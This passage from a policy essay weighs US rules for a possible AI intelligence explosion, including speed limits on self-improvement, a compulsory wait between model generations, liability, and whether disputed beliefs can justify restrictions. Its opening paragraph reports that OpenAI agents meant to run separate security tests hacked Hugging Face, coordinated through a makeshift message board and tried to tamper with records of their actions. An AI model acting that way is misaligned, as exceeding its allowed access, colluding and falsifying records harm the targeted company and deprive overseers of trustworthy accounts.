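Most of the recommendations are in the first row, so a sceptic could accept much of the paper without accepting its argument. Isolated networks belong in that row because there is already a reason to use them, even without an intelligence explosion. The OpenAI agents that hacked another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026 were part of a group of about 1,200 that were supposed to complete security tests separately. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with records of what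 they had done.

The hard decisions are in the last row. The measures in the second row would cost little if no intelligence explosion came. Tools for verifying agreements might also have other uses, such as checking that a company runs the model it told regulators about.

### Whether a speed limit would do harm

A limit on growth does little harm if ordinary progress never reaches it. Suppose the limit let a company's models improve as much in three months as they would have in a year at the pace of early 2025. At that pace, without an intelligence explosion, a company would use about a quarter of its allowance. The limit would stop it only if progress became more than four times as fast, and METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has so far about doubled. The harm therefore depends on where CAISI sets the limit, which the draft does not specify.

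The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed something similar in August 2026. Regulators would specify which kinds of automated research were dangerous, and at what level. They would encourage any company that passed that level to move staff and computing power into safety research or into putting existing AI to use. A mistaken limit would then do less harm, because the company would still produce something useful. The institute chose its proposals partly because they would have benefits, or at least few drawbacks, even if the risks turned out to be small. But its 23 recommendations also include tighter export controls on chips, which Narayanan and Kapoor would count as an attempt to keep AI under the control of a few.

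Nobody yet knows how to measure what such a limit would cap. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected to an earlier federal proposal, arguing that there is no agreed way to evaluate recursive self-improvement and that CAISI would have to develop one with the companies it was measuring. As a precedent, it cited a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which still lacks a settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

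A compulsory wait would be easier to enforce. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested one on 30 November. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. A regulator would only need to track the dates and check what the model was doing. With a 90-day wait, a company could complete at most four rounds of self-improvement a year. But the wait would not limit how much a model improved in each round, and it would delay research even if no intelligence explosion was coming.

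The SAFE AI Act may also take effect too late. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. GovAI cites estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, and if nothing else slowed research down, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. If Congress passed the act on the day AI took over all AI research, progress would be about that fast by the time the main rules applied. This calculation leaves out the bottlenecks that sceptics stress, but it suggests that a limit is useful mainly if Congress adopts it before there is proof that it is needed.

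Whether Congress will adopt anything is uncertain. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will control Congress from January and may find some Republican support, but that President Trump dislikes anything that might hold the industry back.

### Who pays for a wrong plan

The regret table adds up a country's gains and losses, so it does not show who bears them. If a government restricts AI and no explosion was coming, the losers include patients whose treatments arrive later and small firms that cannot get the best models. Companies that keep their licences may gain, because they face less competition. If the government spreads access and an explosion comes, the losses could fall on everyone, including people in countries that had no say in the decision.

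Early warning is cheaper, but its mistakes can still harm people. A false alarm could close a data center and put its staff out of work, while a missed threat could leave people exposed because they trusted the system. Governments could compensate people for a closure much more easily than for a pandemic, which is a reason to accept more false alarms when the possible harm is irreversible.

The SAFE AI Act would put some of the cost on developers by making them liable. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful even if its managers think the danger is exaggerated. Narayanan and Kapoor see some value in it, but they note that it can be hard to prove what caused a harm and that the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful development. Liability is also least effective for the worst outcomes, since no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions.

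Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to share AI's benefits more equally, strengthen social safety nets, and perhaps tax AI companies to fund the arts and journalism. They support arts funding because AI has already harmed the arts, whereas Rubin wanted it because he feared a singularity. Since they agree on the policy for different reasons, arts funding is plausibly a no-regret policy, though taxpayers who would prefer a tax cut might disagree.

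### Whether disputed beliefs can justify restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a restriction that imposes little burden may be illegitimate if it depends on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They report that many scholars who opposed California's vetoed AI safety bill had no financial interest in it. These scholars thought the government was exceeding its authority because the reasons given for the bill convinced only people who already shared its assumptions.

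But inaction also exposes people to a risk that they may reasonably reject. AP reports that Amodei last year put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. This estimate is no better founded than others like it, but citizens don't have to believe it to object to a company proceeding when its own chief executive believes it. The principle therefore protects people who bear the risk as well as those who want to build AI. It is a stronger objection to rules that bind ordinary people, such as a ban on running open models at home, than to duties for a few very large companies.

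A government without a plan may also restrict AI less carefully than one with a plan. The Institute for Law & AI describes how the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model after a vulnerability apparently surprised the department. Officials used powers not designed for such systems, and Anthropic had no due process. The institute takes no position on whether the decision was wise, but it wants a law to replace such improvised measures. Someone who worries mainly about the abuse of government power has reason to agree, because a law can state in advance what evidence officials need and how a company can appeal.

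Rules with an agreed trigger are easier to justify to people who doubt the danger. If a limit applied only after models had improved at four times the old rate for six months, a sceptic who thinks this impossible would lose little by accepting it. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would get a limit before the fastest period. The two sides would still have to agree on who measures the rate, which is difficult if only the companies have the data.
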